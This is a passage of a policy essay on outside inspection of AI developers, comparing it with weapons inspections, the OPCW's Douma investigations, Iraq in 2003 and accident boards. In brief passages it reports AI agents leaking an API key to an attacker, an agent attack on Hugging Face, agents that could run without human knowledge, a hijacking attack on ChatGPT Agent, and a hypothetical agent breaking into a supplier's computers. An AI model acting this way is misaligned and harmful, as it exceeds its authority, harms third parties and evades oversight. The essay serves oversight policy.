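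UNSCOM depended on governments for experts and equipment. Scott Ritter, who ran its intelligence gathering, told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that operators sent intercepted messages to Bahrain, where the CIA decoded and interpreted them. In 1999, a UN panel recommended that UNSCOM use the UN's own employees as inspectors wherever possible. An AI inspectorate would need to follow the same rule and use its own computers.

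American developers already face a choice between civilian and intelligence inspectors. In June 2026 the White House put the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of evaluating frontier models' risks. OpenAI wanted a civilian agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to do the job, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). OpenAI executive Chris Lehane cited CAISI's skill at testing rather than fear of spying. A Chinese or European developer would have stronger reasons to want a civilian inspector.

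### The risk of theft

Each additional person or computer with access to a model's weights gives thieves another way to steal them. METR's security incidents are the best evidence that outside evaluators can be a weak point.

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app largely written by AI. A flaw in the app silently switched off its login. An attacker then asked an agent for its API key, the code that lets a program use a developer's models, and the agent gave it (METR, 2026). The attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits, which the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use models heavily, and it had no way to cap spending on the key.

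In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a tool for searching its database of transcripts. A bug in the tool could have let an attacker reach unpublished data, and somebody had mistakenly put sensitive model outputs in the database. An independent researcher found the bug and reported it. The hackers had probed the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

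METR, which developers trust with confidential data, had left a key on a personal server and put data in the wrong database. The stolen key worked only for public models. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident, and its security consultant checked its findings on the first. Outside testing has also let models reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the three intrusions the company disclosed in July 2026 to a misconfigured third-party test environment.

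Both METR incidents began on systems outside any developer's control. Inspectors who work on the developer's premises and computers need not take copies away, and the company can log what they open. Such inspectors add a few people to the many employees who already have access. Developers' own security has also been poor. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders.

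A successful evaluator is a more tempting target for thieves because it works with several companies. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single report, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A standing body that collected all its evidence in one place would attract many thieves. It should leave the evidence with the developer where it can, and keep only hashes of it.

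### Lawsuits and share prices

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the same week the company announced its agreements with four outside assessors. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company lawyer might well conclude that each incident an outsider documents will be cited in a lawsuit.

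Experience with data breaches supports this fear. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans from Capital One in 2019, a court ordered the bank to give customers who were suing it a forensic report that its lawyers had commissioned. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, who interviewed people who respond to breaches, found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing reports at all. The threat of lawsuits therefore made it harder for companies to learn from their failures.

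A legislature can keep an investigator's report out of suits for damages, as American law does for accident reports. But this can't and shouldn't protect a company from the consequences of ignoring a warning.

An inspection's effect on share prices matters more now because, as Reuters reports, Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings. Yet investors often react to the incident itself. Boeing's shares fell about 8 percent on the first trading day after the door plug accident, when the NTSB had barely started its investigation. A company selling shares also has to disclose serious risks to investors, and an inspection can help it find them. A false or premature finding could do serious damage, which is a good reason to let the company comment on the facts before publication.

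### Rivals who go free

In its March 2025 response to a White House consultation on AI policy, OpenAI argued that state laws could burden American developers and would be hard to enforce against Chinese ones. Inspection could similarly hold a company back while its rivals carried on.

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI, but collecting the records took more work. A finding that led the company to delay a model could cost it far more than the inquiry. A company that volunteers for inspection takes on this work and financial risk alone.

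A law that applies to every developer in a market removes the competitive disadvantage of being inspected there. Belfield suggests that governments could also refuse large numbers of advanced chips to companies that reject oversight. Applying this to exports would put pressure on foreign rivals too, but only those that still needed imported chips. Some foreign competitors would probably remain beyond any inspector's reach. This matters more if inspection delays training. Inspectors can check logs while a company keeps training, but a rule that nobody may train until inspectors approve would give an uninspected rival a real lead.

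### Whether inspectors know enough

A developer could fairly ask why it should open its systems to investigators who admit that their tools often make mistakes. The investigators at OpenAI relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details, according to Mother Jones. He also said that good methods for overseeing groups of AI agents were lacking.

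But developers don't have good methods either, and outsiders have found things they missed. In July 2025, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

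In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) noted some minor misbehaviour that the company's own assessment had missed. METR added that there might be other misbehaviour nobody had found.

The skill inspectors need depends on the task. They can already test a product's defences and check whether a company investigated an alert. But nobody inside or outside the companies can reliably tell whether a highly capable model is hiding harmful aims, so developers would be right to doubt an inspector who claimed to certify this.

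### Open-ended mandates

When Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Lehane raised a similar point about the American plan, asking how capable a model would have to be to fall under it. Companies fear that an inspector sent to investigate one question will keep looking until they find a problem.

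Other inquiries have grown beyond their original subject. In 1994, US independent counsel Kenneth Starr took over an investigation of Bill Clinton's property dealings in Arkansas. Four years later, Starr reported to Congress on whether Clinton had lied about an affair with a White House intern. Judges had approved the wider mandate, so requiring outside approval did little to limit the investigation. Congress let the law behind such investigations lapse in 1999.

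A fixed mandate also has a drawback. The agreement at OpenAI excluded the company's handling of earlier warnings, which proved to be one of the most important parts of the story. A better rule would let investigators examine all the causes of an incident but require a new trigger before they investigate an unrelated matter. They would have to pass evidence of a serious unrelated crime to the police, and the law should say so in advance. A body that only reports facts is also less threatening than Starr, who could prosecute.

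### Chemical plants and drug companies

American chemical manufacturers welcomed arms inspectors in the 1990s, but drug and biotechnology companies resisted them. Comparing the two groups can help identify which objections matter most to an industry.

Chemical companies helped write the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on inspections and confidential information, then tested them in seven trial inspections. These details come from *Industry, business support CWC*, the Federation of American Scientists' copy of a White House fact sheet written to win support for the treaty. The government expected the treaty to cover fewer than 2,000 American companies. More than 90 percent of them would have to do little more than fill in a two-page form each year, and only about 140 were likely to receive routine inspections.

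The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and from 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add them. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, a joint paper of August 2000 by industry representatives and arms control scientists (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues), explains that PhRMA, the drug companies' trade association, accepted yearly declarations and challenge investigations. PhRMA rejected routine visits and visits to clarify a declaration because it thought the risk to secrets and to plants' reputations outweighed the visits' value.

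On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the whole proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that inspections would endanger companies' secrets and had "almost no chance" of finding anything useful in a country violating the convention, according to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. The talks collapsed that August.

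One explanation is that biological secrets are easier to steal than chemical ones. Penny Cass, in a note printed beside the paper by Klotz and colleagues, quotes a bill in Congress according to which a single strain of bacteria could represent a large share of a company's investment, and losing it could cost billions. A visitor might carry a strain away on a swab. This explanation fits with PhRMA and the biotechnology association's support for the chemical treaty, which shows they had no general objection to inspectors. But it does not explain why PhRMA accepted challenge investigations, which would have been more intrusive than the visits it refused. PhRMA probably expected those investigations to be rare.

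Trade also mattered, because the chemical treaty restricts trade with countries that stay out, and the manufacturers' association estimated that this put $500 million to $600 million a year at risk. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Heritage Foundation suspected that the association mainly wanted to sell more chemicals abroad. But by 1997 the association had supported the treaty for more than a decade, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, so its support began before negotiators had settled the trade rules.

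Reputation better explains the chemical companies' early support. The herbicide Agent Orange and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, had damaged their reputations, and supporting a disarmament treaty could help repair them. Drug companies' reputations were less damaged, and a visit from suspicious inspectors could hurt them more.

The industries' experience of inspection also differed. Chemical companies had helped plan their trial inspections. Drug companies remembered a Russian delegation's 1994 visit to a Pfizer plant in Indiana, which the State Department had handled badly. They also doubted that visits would achieve anything. "No one can tell us why such inspections will be good," an industry source told the trade publication BioWorld.

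An article from the Arms Control Association explains an answer to that complaint. A government would prefer to hide a weapons programme in a commercial plant, where it could buy equipment without attracting attention. Random visits would push the programme into a secret site, which is riskier and more complicated to run. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, replied that a guilty state would declare the incriminating rooms confidential. If so, the protections that drug companies wanted would also have protected states that cheated.

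The companies' objections may not have decided the protocol's fate. The Pentagon and the CIA had secret biodefence research to protect, and Mahley complained that the protocol would not protect such work well enough. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, wrote that Clinton's administration would have embraced the protocol. If she was right, a different administration could have accepted it despite the companies' objections.

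Reputation and the trial inspections seem to explain most of the difference between the industries. AI companies resemble both industries. A model's weights, like a strain of bacteria, are easy to copy and hold much of a company's value, but the companies also have a reputation to repair after the incidents of 2026. They could plan trial inspections with a future inspectorate before a law fixes the rules. More than a dozen senior scientists and managers from the drug industry planned trial inspections with CSIS (2004), a Washington research institute, but this was three years too late for the protocol.

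### Why developers invite inspectors

Developers' most obvious motive for accepting outside inspection is credibility. After a company's agents have attacked somebody, its assurances about its own models have little credibility, and a favourable outside report has more. Competition can also push companies towards inspection. Thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman promised outsiders employee-level access in response to a similar pledge from Anthropic.

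A company that already spends heavily on safety can also gain from rules that make its rivals do the same. Anthropic openly supported California's SB 53, according to Transformer, and in June 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework. A company that proposes rules can also shape them, as the chemical manufacturers did.

Insurers could give developers another reason to accept inspection. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, and its customers had a financial reason to let inspectors in. In 2025, several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies. If cover becomes scarce, developers may accept inspection to get it, but there is little sign so far that this prospect has influenced a frontier developer.

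Some developers invite inspection to avoid stricter rules. In ITPro's view, political pressure forced OpenAI to act in November 2026, since the company linked its agreements to the White House accord it had signed in September. Thezvi writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. That is true in the narrow sense that the accord had no legal force, but OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would bring stricter rules.

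Companies can decline inspections that depend on their invitation. In September 2026, Anthropic chose not to submit its latest model to the British government's AI Security Institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

### Unearned reassurance

Critics of invited inspections, by contrast, worry that a narrow review will make a company look safer than it is. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI and its assessors described their work as collaboration, although OpenAI had set different terms for each assessor.

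The German inspection company TÜV Rheinland audited a clothing factory in the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh less than a year before the building collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. The company said its audit had covered working conditions, not the structure. A buyer who knew only that the factory had been audited could easily have assumed that the building was safe.

Reviews that AI developers invite have not always been reassuring. After four developers gave it access, METR concluded in its first Frontier Risk Report that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without human knowledge. Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI do not let OpenAI remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo will list the questions it could not assess.

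A narrow review is better than none if it states its limits as prominently as its conclusions. It becomes harmful when a company uses it to argue that a law is unnecessary, because the law might cover the very questions the review left out.

### Which objections count against inspection itself

Most of the developers' objections are to how inspection might be designed, and a law can address them. It can keep evidence on the developer's computers, limit each inquiry to an incident and its causes, and apply to every company in the market. It can also bar inspectors from working for a rival or an intelligence agency.

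The objection that inspection could help rivals is stronger when the inspectors come from a hostile state and cannot avoid seeing secrets their government could exploit, and refusing them may then be reasonable. Developers are also right to reject an inspection that promises to certify a highly capable model as safe, since nobody knows how to do that.

Developers who fear lawsuits are partly afraid of being held accountable. Inspection makes it easier to show that a company ignored a danger, and an inspection system that removed this risk to companies entirely would also remove one of the main reasons to inspect.

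## When findings are disputed or ignored

Most fact-finding bodies cannot make anyone accept their conclusions, so a finding's authority depends on whether a reader who dislikes it can find a good reason to reject it. Investigators can remove many of those reasons by stating how sure they are, recording who handled the evidence, publishing their methods and printing their colleagues' objections. A report is also harder to ignore if somebody is required to respond to it.

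### Standards of proof

A standard of proof is the level of certainty that investigators require before they state something as a finding. Five are common.

| Standard | What it requires | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts suggesting that something may have happened | Opening an inquiry |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Enough reliable information for a careful person to believe that it happened | UN commissions of inquiry |
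| Balance of probabilities | It is more likely than not | Civil courts |
| Clear and convincing evidence | It is much more likely than not | The UN's 2013 finding of sarin near Damascus |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No other explanation deserves serious belief | Criminal convictions |

The balance of probabilities is the only standard of proof with an obvious numerical threshold, which is anything above 50 percent. American federal judges who answered a survey in the early 1980s put clear and convincing evidence at about 75 percent on average, and proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 90 percent. Lawyers usually consider "reasonable grounds" a lower standard than the balance of probabilities, though some investigators apply the reasonable grounds standard more strictly.

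Fact-finders accept a lower standard of proof than criminal courts, partly because they can't send anyone to prison and partly because they often can't compel witnesses. In the Katanga case, judges at the International Criminal Court noted that human rights reports rest mainly on oral testimony, some of it hearsay, from sources the reports don't name. A prosecutor who wants to use such a report has to gather much of the evidence again.

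Certainty also falls when findings build on each other. Suppose investigators are 80 percent sure that an AI agent broke into a system, 80 percent sure that its training encouraged this if it happened, and 80 percent sure that staff had seen warnings if both earlier findings are right. Each step easily meets the balance of probabilities standard, but the chance that all three findings are true is about 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A report should therefore state how certain investigators are of each finding and of the overall conclusion.

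### Who could name the culprit in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after the sarin attack on Ghouta, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. Reports of chlorine attacks followed within months. In April 2014 the OPCW, the convention's inspectorate, set up a Fact-Finding Mission. It could determine whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them.

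In August 2015 the UN Security Council created a Joint Investigative Mechanism with the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The mechanism blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. On 24 October 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of its mandate. Two days later the mechanism reported that the government had released sarin at Khan Shaykhun, where dozens of people had died that April. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the town. It vetoed two more attempts at renewal, and the mechanism closed in November.

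The OPCW's members then moved attribution to a forum without vetoes. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's own staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia has never accepted this decision, because it regards attribution as the Security Council's business.

The new Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. It makes only factual findings, which connect an act to a person or government. Its report on the town of Douma (OPCW, 2023) distinguishes these from legal findings about whether the act was wrongful and what should follow. In remarks published by the OPCW (2023), the team's coordinator said that member states judge non-compliance and courts judge criminal responsibility.

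### The Douma dispute

On 7 April 2018, during a government offensive against rebel-held Douma, videos appeared of dozens of dead civilians in an apartment building. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and fired missiles at Syrian targets in retaliation a week later. The Fact-Finding Mission did not reach the first site until 21 April, a week after the strikes.

In March 2019 the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. It named nobody, but it indicated that the gas came from cylinders dropped from the air, and as the website Al-Bab (2019) explained, the rebels had no aircraft.

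Two months later a website published a leaked engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had helped examine the cylinders. It found "a higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed", according to LobeLog's *Did Assad Really Use Chemical Weapons in Douma?* That finding would support Syria and Russia's claim that rebels had staged the attack.

A draft of the mission's interim report also leaked. The OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018) says that the victims' rapid, heavy frothing at the mouth and nose did not fit chlorine. Many had also died within a few metres of cleaner air. There was too little evidence to choose between two explanations, a different, undetected poison or deaths with no chemical cause. The draft also could not explain why the cylinders were damaged so little compared with the concrete roofs, and it asked for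 specialist studies.

Henderson took the case to a UN meeting that Russia convened in January 2020. "I'm not a whistleblower," said Henderson (2020) in *Statement by Ian Henderson*. Russia's ambassador, Nebenzia (2020), circulated a summary of the meeting in *Cartas idénticas de fecha 4 febrero de 2020 dirigidas al Secretario General*. According to the summary, Henderson's main complaint was that in July 2018 managers had taken the inspectors who went to Douma off the case, and that the final report was a "complete turnaround" from what the team had understood.

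The OPCW replied two weeks later in its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020). External investigators interviewed 29 people and found that Henderson, whom the report calls Inspector A, had played a minor supporting role and had not seen all the witness interviews, laboratory results or expert studies. He had also ignored an instruction not to contact outsiders and given confidential files to university professors. A second dissenter, Inspector B, had never left the command post in Damascus, had agreed in writing to the published interim report, and had left the organisation before most of the analysis. Both inspectors refused to cooperate with the inquiry.

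This reply weakens the two inspectors' claim to speak for the investigation, but it provides little evidence about whether the cylinders fell from the sky. The inquiry concerned leaks, and did not test Henderson's calculations or address the complaint about the removal of inspectors. Bellingcat's *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 2* (2020) did examine the engineering, and judged Henderson's method inadequate for the task.

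The OPCW could have answered the technical challenge by publishing the studies it had commissioned from three outside experts. Russia asked for them and offered to accept them without the experts' names, but the OPCW refused, citing confidentiality. According to Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*, the OPCW thought it enough to say that the experts were internationally recognised, came from three countries and had separately reached the same conclusions. Readers could therefore check Henderson's calculations but not the official ones.

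Printing a signed dissent in the 2019 report, with the mission's answer beside it, would probably have done less damage than the leak. Courts and accident boards publish dissents, and the Russian commissioner's dissent in the Dogger Bank case did not stop Russia from paying. But an inspector from an accused country might feel obliged to dissent every time. Requiring dissenters to give technical reasons would help readers recognise dissents made out of obligation.

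### The second investigation of Douma

The attribution team re-examined the evidence between January 2021 and December 2022. It reviewed more than 19,000 files, statements from 66 witnesses and data on 70 samples. Experts simulated almost 80,000 cylinder trajectories, and two outside institutions carried out drop trials. A toxicologist who was new to the case studied the symptoms, using two gas dispersion models that specialists had developed independently. The team also tested claims that the scene had been staged, including that somebody had brought in bodies or poured household bleach to imitate chlorine.

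It concluded, on reasonable grounds, that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders. One cylinder ruptured on a roof and quickly filled the building with chlorine, killing 43 people whom the team identified by name. This time the report described the simulation model and its results.

The team had good custody records for the samples from Douma. Inspectors had collected and sealed them in front of Syrian officials, and Syrian representatives were present when the OPCW's laboratory opened them. The records for some other samples were weaker because they began only when inspectors received the samples from witnesses, who had carried them to a neighbouring country.

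Syria never let the team visit Douma. In July 2021 it told the OPCW that the cylinders, which it had promised to keep secure, no longer existed. The team therefore depended on measurements and samples from 2018, and any error in these could affect both investigations. Still, its report is much better evidence than the leaked documents. The draft had only raised questions and asked for specialist studies, and the team used such studies to answer them. Henderson's assessment covered the cylinders but not the medical and chemical evidence.

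Since Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities have supplied some of the evidence it withheld. Syria says it has given the OPCW more than 100,000 pages of documents and access to witnesses, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). *بعثة سوريا لدى منظمة الحظر* (2026), by the state news agency SANA, reports that Syrian teams announced in May 2026 that they had found 54 aerial bombs like those used at Ltamenah in 2017 and 25 ground-launched munitions like those used at Ghouta. The new government has its own reasons to blame the old one, but OPCW inspectors confirmed that there were undeclared weapons. This makes the former government's blanket denials very hard to believe, though it does not settle what happened at Douma.

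The findings had modest effects while Assad was in power. After the team's first report in 2020, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended its voting rights. By January 2026 the team had issued five reports on seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* (2026). The latest report concerned a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita more than nine years earlier. In response, the EU said it was ready to consider further sanctions (The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks* (2026)). In May 2026 Syria announced the arrest of 18 people connected with the weapons programme, but this came only after a change of government.

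### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

The inspectors in Iraq were right about the main question, but the war began anyway. The Security Council had sent them back in November 2002 under resolution 1441, with the right to enter any site immediately. Hans Blix led the search for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and Mohamed ElBaradei of the International Atomic Energy Agency led the nuclear inspections.

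In January 2003 Blix said that Iraq had still not genuinely accepted disarmament, and he listed quantities of anthrax and nerve agent that Iraq could not account for. The inspectors also found that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres, and Iraq began destroying the missiles under their supervision. But the inspectors found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and no active programme to make them, even at sites that foreign intelligence agencies had suggested. Blix warned the Council not to assume that material existed just because nobody could account for it.

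On 7 March ElBaradei reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and said that documents describing a uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic. Blix estimated that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. The inspectors left on 18 March, after 111 days, and the American-led invasion began within two days.

The Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people that the United States sent to find the weapons, published its main report in October 2004. The group found no stockpiles, only a small number of chemical munitions from before 1991. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and its nuclear programme had decayed, although Saddam Hussein hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended.

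The inspectors' failure to find weapons could mean that Iraq had none or that it had hidden them well. The American and British governments were confident that Iraq had hidden them, because of their own intelligence and Iraq's history of deception. But each time inspectors found no weapons at a site an intelligence agency had recommended, that was also evidence against the agency's information, and the governments gave this too little weight.

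The reports did influence other governments. France, Germany and Russia cited the progress of inspections in opposing the war, and the United States and Britain withdrew a draft resolution meant to authorise it because they lacked the votes. The reports helped to deny the invasion the Security Council's approval, but they could not prevent it, because no rule required the two governments to answer the inspectors' evidence before acting. A better report would probably not have stopped the invasion, but more time might have, because further months of searches that found nothing would have made the case for war harder to maintain.

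### Whether to name those responsible

A body that only describes what happened usually gets more cooperation, as the Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission did in Ukraine in 2017. It also makes fewer powerful enemies. By contrast, the Joint Investigative Mechanism lasted little more than two years after it received the power to name governments.

Declining to name a culprit doesn't always bring these benefits. The OPCW's 2019 report on Douma named no one, but the organization still faced the anger that an accusation brings, without having set out and defended the reasoning for one. Leaving out the culprit also lets a guilty party accept that an attack took place and blame somebody else. Governments that want to impose sanctions then have to rely on their own intelligence, which other countries have less reason to trust, particularly since the intelligence on Iraq's weapons proved wrong.

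Having one body establish what happened and another determine who was responsible, as in Syria, lets the first body report sooner and with fewer political obstacles, but at Douma it led to delay. The first report came almost 11 months after the attack and the second nearly five years after it, when the cylinders no longer existed. A single body could avoid much of this by first publishing what happened, keeping the evidence and its staff, and reporting on responsibility later under a separately stated standard of proof.

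### Dividing the cause of an AI incident

Attribution in Syria mostly meant choosing between two sides, but an AI incident can have several causes, because one company trains the model, another deploys it in a product and a user gives it instructions.

Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent breaks into a supplier's computers to find out its prices. The developer had trained the model to be very persistent. The retailer had given it a command line that it didn't need, and an employee had told it not to stop until it had the prices. Investigators could rerun the task in a copy of the original environment and change one factor at a time. The results might look like this:

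| Condition | Break-ins in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Same as in the incident | 40 |
| No command line | 0 |
| A milder instruction | 15 |
| A version of the model trained to be less persistent | 10 |

Removing the command line prevents all 40 break-ins, the milder instruction prevents 25 and the different training prevents 30. These add up to 95, more than twice the actual number, because several of the factors had to be present together. The investigators therefore can't turn the results into shares of blame that add up to 100 percent. They can report how much each change would have reduced the risk and who could have made it. A court or regulator should decide whether the retailer ought to have known better.

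A finding that "the model did it" would be true but not very useful, because nobody can require a model to change its procedures. The outside report on the Hugging Face attack could not establish how much training had contributed, because its scope excluded that question.

An AI body should name companies and explain what each contributed, because outsiders can usually identify them anyway and other customers need to know which product was involved. Naming individual engineers is much harder to justify, because it would discourage others from talking and many people may have contributed to the decision that mattered. The body should also publish an account of how it authenticated its records. Nearly all of them would be what the Leiden Guidelines' *Fact Finding Missions* calls digitally derived evidence.

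### What the recipient of a report must do

Some laws oblige the recipients of a report to answer it, even though they need not follow its advice.

| Report | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|
| NTSB recommendations to the US transport secretary | Reply within 90 days, with reasons for any refusal |
| NTSB recommendations to companies | Nothing |
| Air safety recommendations under EU law | Reply within 90 days, with reasons for taking no action |
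| Coroners' reports on preventing deaths, in England and Wales | Reply within 56 days |
| OPCW attribution reports | The Executive Council and UN Secretary-General consider them, with no deadline |
| Outside reports that AI developers invite | Nothing, unless the developer has agreed otherwise |

The EU's aviation rule is the most useful of these for AI because it covers companies as well as public agencies. Once investigators receive a reply, they have 60 days to say whether they find it adequate, so they must respond even to a refusal. A deadline for replies achieves less on its own. Coroners can't penalise anyone who misses theirs, and many recipients have replied late or not at all.

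Accident boards do fairly well at getting their recommendations adopted without the power to give orders. The NTSB has usually put its long-run adoption rate at a little over 80 percent. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) lists 113 recommendations closed that year with an acceptable response and 12 with an unacceptable one, a success rate of about 90 percent. The 113 successes were well below the five-year average of 188.

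Closure figures overstate adoption, because a recommendation can stay open for years while its recipient resists. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard were open with responses the board considered unacceptable. Sixty of these were addressed to the Federal Aviation Administration, which had nine others closed acceptably and six closed unacceptably during the year. Adding the open cases to one year's closures would not give a true adoption rate either, because the open cases had built up over many years.

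An adoption rate also counts easy and difficult changes equally. The board recorded a success in 2025 when the pipeline regulator issued a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt safety management systems. After a crash in 1969, the board began urging railways to install automatic systems that stop trains before a collision. Congress did not require them until 2008, after another crash killed 25 people in California, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

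Some recipients act before they get a recommendation. The NTSB counted 356 such safety actions in 2025. After a Boston streetcar derailed, for example, investigators could not tell why its operator had run a signal, because the streetcar had no cameras. They explained the benefits of cameras to the transit authority, which began fitting them to all its streetcars. A company that has just had an accident has its own reasons to act, and none of these figures measures how many of the changes would have happened without the board.

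Ninety days is probably too long for AI, given how often developers release models. A law could instead require a developer to answer urgent recommendations before releasing the affected model or expanding its use inside the company, and within 30 days in any case. The developer could refuse to follow a recommendation but would have to publish its reasons, and the investigators could publish their reply. A regulator with the power to stop a release would then have both sides' arguments.
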